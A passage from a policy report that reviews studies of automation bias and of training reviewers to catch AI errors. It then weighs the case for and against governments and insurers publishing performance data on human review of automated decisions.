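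Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% in classes that had not had it. They also rejected more of the good ones (25.6% compared with 20.8%), but that difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a poor suggestion, they were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question (59.2% compared with 27.9%). They were also better at judging whether its answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

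The workshop seems to have improved pupils' judgement as well as making them more suspicious, but the study is weaker than a randomised trial. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop were absent from the test. If the less diligent pupils stayed away, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The task also differs from review, since the pupils mostly judged questions before putting them to a machine. Still, Clerc and colleagues had pupils practise checking real output, and the Estonian text included no such practice, so their result is also consistent with the view that practice is what helps.

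### Teaching where one model fails

Supporters of AI literacy training want a course to list the kinds of case that a particular system gets wrong. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that writes such a list. It works in four steps:

1. Record how people do the task alone, and when they rely on the AI if nobody has trained them.
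2. Search for groups of similar cases in which people would do better to rely on the AI more, or to ignore it more.
3. Have a language model describe each group in words, and refine the description using examples that do and do not belong to the group.
4. Teach these descriptions to new users, along with whether to use or ignore the AI in each group.

Because of the second step, the software looks for cases in which people's own habits lead them to make mistakes, rather than just listing the machine's errors. If people already notice that the AI fails on night-time photographs, a lesson about it wastes their time.

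The researchers tested the training on people judging whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Each group had about 50 participants, and each participant judged 20 photographs. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI was right 79.0% of the time. Untrained people who saw the AI's advice scored 77.2%, so the advice did not help them. Trained people who saw it scored 82.6%, better than either people or the AI alone.

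The untrained participants had also seen a card describing the AI and its accuracy on various kinds of image, so the gain of about 5 points came on top of that basic information. Trained participants chose the AI's answer more often than untrained ones (25.5% against 16.5%), so part of the benefit may have come from using good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The content of the training also seems to have mattered. When the researchers taught groups of cases found by a different method, accuracy was 80.4%, not reliably better than with no training.

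On a second task, multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5, training did not improve accuracy, which was 74.4% with it and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues think there was little left to teach, because the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone and its written explanations often showed when an answer was uncertain. GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Training might help more with models whose explanations of wrong answers sound confident, or the errors of such models might be harder to describe.

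Reminding people of the rules during the task did not help either. In the traffic-light task, people who were trained and then saw a recommendation on each image about whether to use the AI scored 79.9%. On the multiple-choice questions, such recommendations seemed to lower untrained people's accuracy by about 5 points. In an earlier version of the method, participants had to work out for themselves what the difficult cases had in common. Only half of them got it right, and those who did performed better. Many reviewers may miss the pattern if a course only shows them examples of errors, so they probably also need it stated clearly.

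### Physicians who had taken a course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who, unlike these participants, were professionals with long training in how to use AI. To enter the study, they had to have completed 20 hours of instruction in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025 the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and their usual references. One group received unaltered recommendations. The other received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

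Physicians offered error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. If the errors affected only the three patients to whom they applied, the gap for those patients was about 28 points, twice as large. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication that summarised the trial, so some physicians in the planted-error group would not have seen the errors.

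The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training were still vulnerable to bad advice that they were free to ignore. It cannot show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

Even the 14-point gap may overstate automation bias, because nobody in the trial worked without AI. Good advice may have lifted the error-free group above what physicians could manage alone. If so, a physician who ignored a planted error and diagnosed the patient unaided would still score lower than one who had the correct answer on the screen. The gap may therefore reflect both the harm done by bad advice, which is automation bias, and the loss of good advice. A third group without AI, like the one that Vicente and Matute added, would have separated the two effects.

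Studies can overstate the benefit of a course for doctors if they don't separate its effect from that of the AI the doctors use. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* associates a tailored course with better diagnosis, treatment plans and advice to patients, but the doctors had both the course and the AI, and no group had the AI alone. The researchers left out such a group because they thought doctors would not take long tests twice without getting a course in return. An agency could avoid this problem by giving half of its reviewers the course before the test and the other half the same course afterwards.

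In a further trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw two cues as they decided. One gave ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark test. The other rated the advice for each case red, amber or green. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

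These cues are closer to a second opinion than to training, because they show the physician which recommendation to doubt. Even a well-trained physician may be unable to work that out alone. The trial tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown, but the general accuracy figure was the same for every case and could not have identified the bad recommendations.

The case-by-case rating is itself automated, so physicians may also trust it when it is wrong. A physician who follows the rating may do well as long as it is right, but if the models that produce it share ChatGPT's mistake, it will show green just when the physician most needs a warning. Tests with planted errors probably understate this risk, because the researchers put the errors into one model's advice and nothing would lead the other models to make the same mistake. Before an agency relied on such a signal,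 it would have to test it on errors that its own system had made naturally, and measure how often the signal turned people away from correct advice.

### The West Point comparison

Military education lasts years rather than hours. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

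Across all trials in the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The researchers suggest that the cadets' education, which includes the use of AI, may explain the gap, but they accept that they have not proved it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students, and the cadets were already far better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice against the public's 52%. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar. Once the researchers accounted for group membership, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed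 wrong advice, although one would expect them to if AI education explained the cadets' advantage.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. But these percentages probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice in total, and the researchers counted 1,592. Someone who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice, so the figures give no clear idea of the cadets' false override rate.

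### How long the effects last

The longest known gap between a lesson and a test in these experiments is two days, in the French school. The Berlin students kept up their checking for about two hours after meeting an error. Clerc and colleagues call for studies of whether pupils retain what they learned. Such studies are needed even more for reviewers, who may take a course once a year and spend the months in between seeing a machine make correct decisions. Until someone tests trained and untrained reviewers after six months, an agency has no good basis for choosing an annual course over a monthly one. An agency could find the answer itself by staggering the training and keeping the results from its own seeded errors.

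In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the people who had the training, warning or cue. A dash means there is no entry.

| Type of training | Comparison | Effect on missed errors | Effect on false overrides | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to silent failures | Bahner and colleagues: exposure and warning v. warning alone | First silent fault missed by 18.2% v. 80%; second by 18.2% v. 22.2%; no difference on a wrong diagnosis | — | Within 100 minutes |
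| Exposure to a wrong diagnosis | Reichenbach and colleagues: exposure and warning v. warning alone | 4.5% v. 20.4% followed a later wrong diagnosis | — | Within about two hours |
| General warning | Vicente and Matute: warning v. none | Errors on 17% v. 30% of critical pictures, then 32% v. 35% in a repeat | Little or no change | Same session |
| Instruction to be sceptical | Peters and Scharlau: instruction v. neutral wording | No improvement in overall performance | — | Same experiment |
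| AI literacy text | Puppart and Aru: full text v. brief introduction | Accepted 48.7% v. 55.9% of wrong answers; could be chance | Rejected 36.8% v. 19.1% of correct answers | Same session |
| AI literacy workshop | Clerc and colleagues: workshop v. none, not randomised | Accepted 51.5% v. 66.7% of poor suggestions | Rejected 25.6% v. 20.8% of good suggestions; could be chance | Two days later |
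| Onboarding on one model's weak spots | Mozannar and colleagues: onboarding v. basic information | Only overall accuracy: 82.6% v. 77.2% on traffic lights, 74.4% v. 75.0% on questions | — | Same study |
| 20-hour AI literacy course | Qazi and colleagues: no untrained group | — | — | — |
| Accuracy cues | 72 trained physicians: cues v. none | Only overall score: 7.6 points higher | — | While the cues were on screen |
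| Military education | Kahn and colleagues: cadets v. public, not randomised | Followed wrong advice in 3.9% v. 9.0% of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% v. 45.1%, but the measure is doubtful | — |

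## The case for publishing data on human review

An agency that tests its reviewers with seeded errors learns how many they catch. Claimants, legislators and other agencies learn nothing from the test unless the agency publishes the results. In the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted organisations to report on human consideration and fallback at regular intervals, for as long as the system is in use and in a form that computers can read. The reports would cover:

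- how many requests for human consideration people made, and of what types
- which fallbacks the organisation used
- how many people had to ask again
- the mean wait for each type of request, and the longest wait
- the procedures for handling requests, and how accessible they proved when tested
- who chose a human alternative to the automated system, how long it took and how much extra trouble it caused them
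- whether people found the notices and opt-out instructions short, clear and accessible
- in sensitive areas such as health and employment, how the organisation trains its staff and governs the system, what goals it set and whether it met them

Most of these items concern access and speed. The passage also mentions effectiveness, and the summary of the principle adds outcomes, but neither gives a way to measure them. An agency could therefore publish every figure on the list without revealing how many of the software's errors its reviewers catch. Judging whether the review works requires more data, such as override rates, overturn rates and results on seeded errors.

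### What publication could achieve

Published data would most directly help people deciding whether to contest a decision. Suppose an agency demands $5,000 from a claimant, and an appeal would cost the claimant $250 in travel and lost wages. Considering only the money, the appeal is worth making if the chance of winning is above 5%. A claimant who believes that agencies never back down may pay the $5,000, but one who reads that the agency reverses 40% of contested decisions will probably appeal, and would be right to do so even if their case were much weaker than average.

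In Michigan, claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings, although the state later reversed about 70% of those they had not appealed. A published overturn rate might have encouraged more of them to appeal. It would not have helped the many who did not hear of the finding until the deadline had passed, so publication cannot replace proper notice.

Claimants need to know how long a review is likely to take. Someone who expects an answer in ten days may be able to ask their landlord to wait, but someone who expects it in five months needs emergency help now. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that reconsideration is useful only if it is timely, and that systems able to withhold wages should offer it immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. People outside an organisation cannot check whether its reviews are timely unless it publishes waiting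 times.

Outsiders could also use the figures to find reviews that never change anything. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), guidance for public bodies on describing their software, gives public scrutiny and accountability as reasons for publishing. In one of the *Blueprint*'s examples, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she was wrongly denied pain relief. She tracked down the cause, but the doctors were afraid to override the system. The hospital could have stated truthfully that a doctor makes the final decision, but an override count close to zero would have given a journalist or inspector a reason to ask whether doctors felt free to disagree with the software.

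A count of zero overrides can be informative if someone has tested the software separately. Suppose the tests show that it gets 1% of decisions wrong, and reviewers change none of the next 10,000. The software probably made about 100 errors among them. If reviewers had a 3% chance of catching each error, they would have about a 5% chance of missing all 100 (0.97 to the power of 100). Their catch rate is therefore very likely below 3%. Override rates above zero are harder to interpret because they include changes that made a correct decision wrong.

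Repeat requests can reveal a different failure. Under the *Blueprint*, an effective review is one whose result reaches every part of the automated system, undoes the consequences of the old decision and helps prevent the same error in future. If a reviewer clears a claimant but a second database keeps the fraud marker, the claimant will need another review within months. The agency would count two successful reviews, and only the figure for repeat requests would show that the first correction had failed.

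Figures in a common format would help buyers and legislators compare systems. Suppose a state is choosing between two fraud-detection products, each already used by another state. Each product flags 1,000 claims a month, and reviewers spend 30 minutes on each flag, or 500 hours in total. They reject 100 of the first product's flags and 600 of the second's, leaving 900 and 400 confirmed findings. Each finding therefore takes about 33 minutes of staff time with the first product and 75 with the second. If the two groups of reviewers are equally good, the second product would have to be much cheaper to be worth buying. Knowledge Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page that promotes the UK scheme to public bodies, argues that completing a record already helps them ask the right questions when they build or buy software.

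Legislators have a similar need. Ben Green wants agencies to prove that their planned oversight works before the public approves an algorithm. An agency that has never used a product has no such evidence of its own, but it could start with other agencies' published results.

Researchers could use the same data to learn which training works and how long its effects last. The published experiments don't settle either question. Suppose 20 agencies publish their results on seeded errors every quarter, and ten start monthly practice in January and the rest in July. A researcher could compare the two groups in the spring and again the following year, at almost no cost. The agencies would need to use similar seeded errors and report when they trained their staff. The UK government hopes its records will highlight good practice, but readers need results as well as descriptions to know which practices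 are good.

Finally, an organisation that must publish a number has to collect it. With a related aim, the Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. Michigan produced such figures only after claimants had sued, although it could have obtained them years earlier by sampling.

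This last argument supports measurement more strongly than publication. The UK government recommends that a body complete a record even when it cannot release any of it, because the work makes staff think through risks and responsibilities. An agency could likewise count overrides without publishing the results. Publication adds pressure, because a missing or bad figure is harder to ignore when outsiders are waiting for it.

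Governments and policy groups also expect publication to increase trust. The Federation of American Scientists argues that federal guidance on inventories and ways to contest decisions does much to build trust in government AI. But more trust is a benefit only where the system deserves it. If an agency's reviewers catch only 10% of errors, accurate reporting should make people trust it less, which would also be a good result.

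### What governments already have to publish

A description of human review covers who checks a decision, what they can change and how someone can appeal. Performance figures show how often people use the process, how long it takes and what the outcomes are. Michigan could have described its several levels of appeal in a way that was accurate and reassuring, but only figures would have shown how few people used them.

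Most existing duties require descriptions. In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 tells federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and post a public version. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the questions. For each deployed, high-impact use, the agency picks answers from a menu to say whether it has:

- established sufficient and periodic training for operators
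- an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm
- an established process for people to appeal or contest the outcome

OMB's questions do not cover how many people appealed, how long they waited or how many won. An agency whose appeals take a week and one whose appeals take two years can both answer yes. A "no" is still useful, because it shows claimants and legislators which protection is missing.

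In other respects the inventory resembles what the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted. Agencies publish it as a machine-readable spreadsheet. They may leave out details that the law protects, but not to hide inefficiency or administrative error or to avoid embarrassment. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, with about half of those uses deployed or in pilots. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, has already compared agencies' inventories with the federal requirements, the kind of outside check that supporters of publication want.

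The inventory has large gaps, though. The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other agencies' national security systems are exempt. Agencies don't have to answer the questions on training and appeals for pilots or for uses that are not high-impact. Human review can itself affect whether a use counts as high-impact, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the government's personnel agency. OPM thinks the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted result. It adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. Even so, an agency that believes its officials review the output independently may not have to answer questions about their training, and outsiders would have no figures to test that belief.

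Canada comes closest to requiring performance data. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently each automated system meets the programme's objectives. The duty concerns the system as a whole, so a department might meet it by reporting that software had halved processing times, without mentioning reviewers. The Government of Canada's page on the directive, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, has listed guidance on this duty as "upcoming".

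Canadian departments must also publish an impact assessment before they start using a system. The assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. For all but the lowest-impact systems, departments must also have experts review the system and publish the review or a summary. Like the American questions about training and appeals, these documents mostly cover plans and safeguards, and departments complete them before any reviewer has handled a real case.

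The 2024 draft would have moved the effectiveness information to a central government portal. It would also have required departments to record overrides, but not to publish the counts. Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025, and the changes included stronger testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The directive covers more kinds of software than the American inventory does. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 federal institutions, and to systems that only advise an officer who makes the final decision. It also covers software that follows rules people have written, which OMB's memorandum excludes, if the software replaces or assists judgement. The directive would probably cover a Canadian federal system that inferred fraud from unanswered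 questionnaires, as Michigan's did, because deciding whether someone intended to deceive takes judgement.

The UK's standard requires the fullest description of human review. Public bodies complete records explaining in their own words what people decide, how they can review the software's output, what training they must have and how the public can appeal. The UK government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to complete these records, and it encourages other public bodies to do so.

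The UK guidance leaves performance figures to the body that publishes the record. It suggests measures of accuracy, privacy and computing efficiency, all of which concern the software. Its fictional example is a council whose software allocates about 3,000 school places a year. Staff check the allocations before families hear of them and can override the software. The council says it collects figures on overrides and successful appeals, but the example record does not give them, so a parent could not learn from it how often appeals succeed.

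The European Union's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, which will include some that private companies sell. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to enter the system's intended purpose, a basic description of how it works and, for most uses, its instructions. Public bodies that use a system must add summaries of their impact assessments, which may describe human oversight and complaint procedures. Neither group has to enter override rates, waiting times or appeal results. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

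The EU's 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus, reduced the information that organisations must register, according to a summary from the European Parliament. The European Commission had also wanted to drop registration for systems that fall within a high-risk category but that their providers judge to be exempt, for instance because they only prepare work for a person to finish. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust. The political agreement kept the registration requirement for these systems, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The requirement matters for human review because a provider can claim the exemption on the ground that a person will make the actual decision.

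| Duty | What it makes public about human review | Does it require figures on how the review performs? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Menu answers on operator training, fail-safe and appeals, for deployed high-impact uses | No |
| Canada's directive (2023 version) | Impact assessment, expert review and ways to challenge decisions | Not specifically; it requires information on the whole system's effectiveness and efficiency |
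| UK standard | Written descriptions of human decisions, training and appeals | No; each body chooses its own measures |
| EU AI Act database (as adopted in 2024) | Instructions for most systems, and public bodies' summaries of impact assessments | No |

The American, Canadian and British duties apply only to public bodies, but separate rules require health insurers and online platforms to report some counts of appeals or complaints and their results.

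### A specimen report

A useful report could fit on one page. The example below, from an imaginary benefits agency, covers three months in which the agency's software screened 40,000 claims and flagged 2,000 as fraudulent. Reviewers checked every flagged claim before the agency sent a decision.

| Line in the report | Result | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers rejected | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | A journalist could ask what had changed if the share fell to 1% |
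| Fraud findings that people contested | 352 of 1,760 (20%): 264 about income, 53 about identity, 35 about other matters | A legislator could ask the agency to check its income data |
| Results | 300 decided, of which 120 reversed (40%); 52 pending | A claimant could judge whether to appeal |
| Waiting time | Mean 24 days, median 10, longest 150 | A claimant with rent due could apply for emergency help |
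| Repeat requests | 30 people contested the same error again | A legal aid office could check whether corrections reach every database |
| Fallback | The online identity check failed for 11 hours; staff served 640 people, who waited 50 minutes on average and 4 hours at most | A budget committee could decide whether the agency needs more staff on call |
| People who chose a caseworker over the online system | 1,900 of 40,000 applicants; 58% were over 60 | A charity for older people could find out what put them off |
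| Accessibility test | 31 of 40 testers found the appeal form within five minutes, including 4 of the 10 who used screen readers | A disability group could press for a better form and check the next report |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers caught 62 of 100 and wrongly changed 6 of 100 correct decisions | Another agency could compare its own reviewers |
| Training | All five reviewers began monthly practice on known errors just before this period; the catch rate had been 45% | A researcher could compare agencies that train differently |
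| Goal | Decide 95% of contested cases within 30 days; achieved 90% | A legislator could ask what delayed the rest |

The lines on rejected flags, results and seeded errors go beyond the *Blueprint*'s itemised list. Without them, the page would show that people could reach a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer helped them. The seeded-error line gives both the catch rate and the false override rate, so readers can see that reviewers did not raise their catch rate just by rejecting more flags. With only 100 seeded errors, the 62% catch rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the agency should print that margin beside the rate.

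The median wait is another addition. Suppose 270 of the 300 contested cases took 10 days and the other 30 took 150. The mean wait is 24 days and the median is 10. A claimant who saw only the mean and the longest wait, the two wait figures in the *Blueprint*, could not tell that most people get an answer in 10 days and that one in ten waits five months.

Much of the page would cost little to produce. The UK government estimates that writing one of its descriptive records takes three to five hours once a team has the information. An agency's case files should already contain the dates, types and results of appeals, so a computer could count them every quarter. The accessibility test and the seeded errors need staff time, so an agency with little money could run them once a year and update the other lines more often.

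## The case for withholding or limiting the data

An organisation can measure its human review without publishing the results. The US government proposed that health insurers publish data on prior authorisation, the permission doctors must get before an insurer will pay for some treatments. The data would include how many requests insurers denied and how many of those they approved on appeal. AHIP (2023), the insurers' trade association, asked the government to drop the requirement, or at least to let insurers report the figures confidentially to their regulator. British government departments have refused to release even descriptions of their anti-fraud software.

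The objections apply to some kinds of information much more than others. A threshold ("staff check every claim above $900") can show a reader how to avoid review, and case details can reveal who was involved. Totals and average waiting times rarely do either.

### Helping people cheat

Tax and benefits agencies argue that people will use information about their checks to evade them. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, whose business specialises in tax relief for research and development, asked HMRC, the UK tax authority, how the team that checks claims for this relief used language models and what its policies on human oversight were. According to the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), HMRC said that releasing details of its methods would show where it was focusing its resources and help people evade its controls. HMRC first confirmed that it held the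 information, then refused to confirm or deny it. The ICO, the regulator that handles complaints about such refusals, sided with HMRC, reasoning that ambiguity makes fraudsters less sure of success and so deters them.

Suppose a false claim pays $1,000 and getting caught costs $4,000. Cheating then pays on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%, and someone who doesn't know the chance may decide not to risk it. If the agency publishes its $900 threshold, the cheat will ask for $890. If it publishes catch rates showing that reviewers spot 90% of false addresses but 10% of forged payslips, the cheat will forge a payslip.

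Publishing waiting times would not help people cheat. The case for publishing an overall catch rate is less clear, because a rate of 60% would probably deter cheating but a rate of 5% could encourage it. The agencies whose reviewers most need outside scrutiny therefore have the best argument for secrecy.

The tribunal overturned the ICO's decision in August 2025. To rely on this exemption, a public body must show that disclosure would, or would be likely to, cause real harm, and the tribunal found that HMRC had offered no evidence of it. Secrecy also seemed to discourage honest claims. Annual claims for the relief had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 to 66,000, and the tribunal thought it plausible that this was due as much to honest companies giving up as to deterred fraudsters. Elsbury had described businesses that repaid the relief rather than answer letters they suspected AI had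 written. The ICO did not attend the hearing, so his evidence went unchallenged. The tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information, and then either supply it or give its grounds for refusing.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, has had more success with the same argument. *Shedding light on the DWP Part 2*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the department uses an algorithm to flag people for investigation but would not reveal the algorithm's code or the categories of data it uses. ICO (2023) allowed the department to withhold an analysis of whether its anti-fraud measures were fair. ICO (2024) allowed it to withhold some information about its machine-learning models for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age.

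The fraud argument is weaker against publishing a fairness analysis than against publishing code. If an analysis shows that software wrongly flags older people more often, fraudsters can do little with that, because they can't change their age. The analysis might also describe the software's rules, but the department could redact those. It considered redaction in a similar case, when Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked for its assessments of the data protection risks of its anti-fraud AI. The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* records that the department at first withheld them all. Cornerstone Barristers' *DWP’s use of A.I. under scrutiny* reports that, after an internal review, the department decided it could release redacted copies.

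### Figures that mislead and figures that distort

AHIP mainly objected that denial rates mislead the public. Insurers often deny a request because the doctor left out test results, and approve it once the results arrive. They deny others because the medical evidence does not support the treatment. A bare percentage counts both against the insurer. In a 2025 letter on claims for payment, included in a collection of public submissions, *Comment on CMS-2025-0041* (2025), AHIP gave the example of a provider that submits the same claim three times. The insurer pays one and rejects the two duplicates, so the published figures show two denials out of three claims, although the insurer paid for everything the patient received. AHIP asked the government to count only final outcomes and, citing early results from its own study, suggested that insurers ultimately deny less than 3.5% of claims.

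Removing duplicates makes sense, but counting only final outcomes would hide the work of human reviewers. If an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment and the patient wins an appeal five weeks later, the case would look like an ordinary approval, with no sign that a person had corrected a wrong decision. Giving reasons with any published denials, as AHIP requests, would solve more of the problem.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, kept public reporting in its final rule of February 2024 but did not require insurers to publish reasons. It accepted that some patients would not understand all the data, but thought the figures could help patients start a conversation with an insurer or doctor.

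Publishing a figure can also change the work it is meant to measure. Suppose an agency publishes the share of appeals it decides within 30 days. An appeal still undecided on day 31 can no longer improve the figure, so a manager who wants to raise it will move staff to newer cases and leave the old one waiting. If the agency publishes its overturn rate, a manager who wants a low rate can press reviewers to uphold doubtful decisions.

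An agency can make its figures harder to game by including ones that would expose the gaming, such as the longest wait alongside the share of cases decided on time. It can also have someone outside the review team choose and score the errors planted to test reviewers. Keeping the figures secret would not remove the problem, because managers also set internal targets, but publication gives managers more reason to care how the numbers look.

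Some commenters on CMS's rule feared that insurers would use bad figures to deter patients who need expensive treatment. An insurer could make approval for such treatment so burdensome that these patients enrol with a competitor, which saves the first insurer money. CMS replied that publication does not create such behaviour, that the law already forbids insurers to discriminate against sick people, and that competition would push insurers to improve. The rule also limits the danger because insurers publish only combined totals for all services, so patients cannot see which treatments an insurer tends to refuse.

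The same limit makes the figures less useful to honest readers. The American Hospital Association (AHA 2026) wants separate figures for each service, posted in a standard form in one place. Such figures would help patients with cancer choose an insurer, but they would also make it easier for an insurer to drive those patients away.

### Identifying claimants and reviewers

Readers can sometimes identify people from small numbers. Suppose a small town's housing office reports 60 contested decisions, of which 41 concerned income, 16 identity and 3 domestic violence. Neighbours might guess who the three were and learn from the results who had won. If the office left only the 3 blank, a reader could recover it by subtracting 41 and 16 from 60, so the office would have to hide a second number or merge two categories. Publishing percentages carries the same risk, since anyone who knows the total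 can work out that 5% of 60 is 3.

CMS (2026) has proposed that insurers publish counts beside their percentages. Readers could then tell whether a 50% success rate on appeal came from 2 cases or 2,000, but the counts would also expose small groups. When CMS releases data about patients, its usual policy is to hide any count from 1 to 10.

Limiting the data also helps protect reviewers. People who rule on a politician's deleted post or a voter's signature may receive threats if angry readers can trace the decision to them, which can happen even if a report names no one. If a platform reports that it has one moderator for a particular language, that person's friends and colleagues will know who made every decision about posts in that language.

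Publishing figures only for the whole organisation avoids most of this risk. Individual scores on seeded errors are usually too imprecise to publish anyway. However, hiding reviewers' identities causes problems for the people they make decisions about. Elsbury told the tribunal that small companies had to write to a shared HMRC address with no named caseworker, and that different staff sent them repetitive and inconsistent challenges. An agency could give each claimant a single contact, identified by a staff number or first name.

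### Trade secrets

Companies that sell decision software may fear that rivals will copy it. A list of the data the software uses and the weight it gives each item would help rivals do so, as would a thousand examples of cases it got wrong. Publishing the seeded errors themselves would also let vendors adjust their software to those cases and let reviewers memorise them.

The White House's *Blueprint* accepts part of this argument. For sensitive areas, it asks companies to consider limited confidentiality waivers where outsiders need them for proper oversight, with safeguards for trade secrets. It also allows source code to be shared privately in lawsuits, under a court order if necessary.

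Totals reveal much less. If reviewers reject 240 of a product's 2,000 fraud flags, a rival learns nothing from that figure about how the product works. The vendor might lose sales if buyers conclude that the software is poor, but avoiding embarrassment is a different interest from protecting an invention.

### Lawsuits and confidential safety reporting

Suppose a hospital tests its doctors and finds that they catch only 30% of the errors made by its diagnostic software. A manager records this in a frank memo and recommends changes. A year later, a patient harmed by such an error sues, and the memo becomes evidence that the hospital knew of the danger. Lawyers for other hospitals may then advise them to write vaguer memos or not to run the test. Publishing the results would make this worse, since patients' lawyers would not have to ask for them.

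Aviation offers the best-known solution. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many were reluctant to admit them to the agency that could suspend them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme in 1976 and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who has misheard an altitude, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts may telephone to ask for details. They then remove anything that identifies the pilot and return the part of the form with the pilot's name. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it generally waives the penalty as long as the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record. NASA publishes the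 anonymous accounts in a database so other pilots can learn from them.

In health care, the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects similar reports. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, and lawyers for an injured patient generally cannot obtain the analysis or use it in court. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records, so the patient can still find out what happened. The government publishes statistics from the pooled, anonymous reports and, separately, infection rates for individual hospitals.

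These schemes make a good case for protecting what reviewers admit about their own work. A benefits reviewer might write, "I agreed without opening the payslips because I had 40 files left." The agency needs to know this, but the reviewer is unlikely to write it if it could lead to dismissal. The schemes do not support hiding the number of appeals or the average wait, because those figures come from case files and do not depend on anyone admitting a mistake.

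Confidential reports also cannot replace measurement. People choose whether to send them, so a fall from 50 reports to 20 could mean that reviewers made fewer mistakes or that they became more afraid to report them. NASA warns that its confidential reports cannot show how common a problem is.

Results on seeded errors fall between these two kinds of information. They are totals, but they exist only because an organisation chose to test its reviewers, and it might not test them if it risked having to publish a bad result. The law could require the test, but the organisation could still plant errors that are easy to catch.

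### The cost for small organisations

Publication costs small organisations more per decision. Suppose a full report takes 80 hours of work at $50 an hour, or $4,000. That is 10 cents a claim for an agency that handles 40,000 claims, and $10 a claim for one that handles 400. The smaller agency may also have an overturn rate based on only five appeals, which readers can learn very little from.

Many commenters on CMS's rule complained about the work involved. CMS replied that insurers probably already tracked much of the data for their own purposes. That is a good answer for a national insurer but a weaker one for a small council that keeps its appeals in paper files. Such a council could publish only the number of appeals, their results and the waiting times, and share the cost of testing reviewers with neighbouring councils. Exempting it altogether would leave its residents with less protection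 than people in a city, though a wrong decision harms them just as much.

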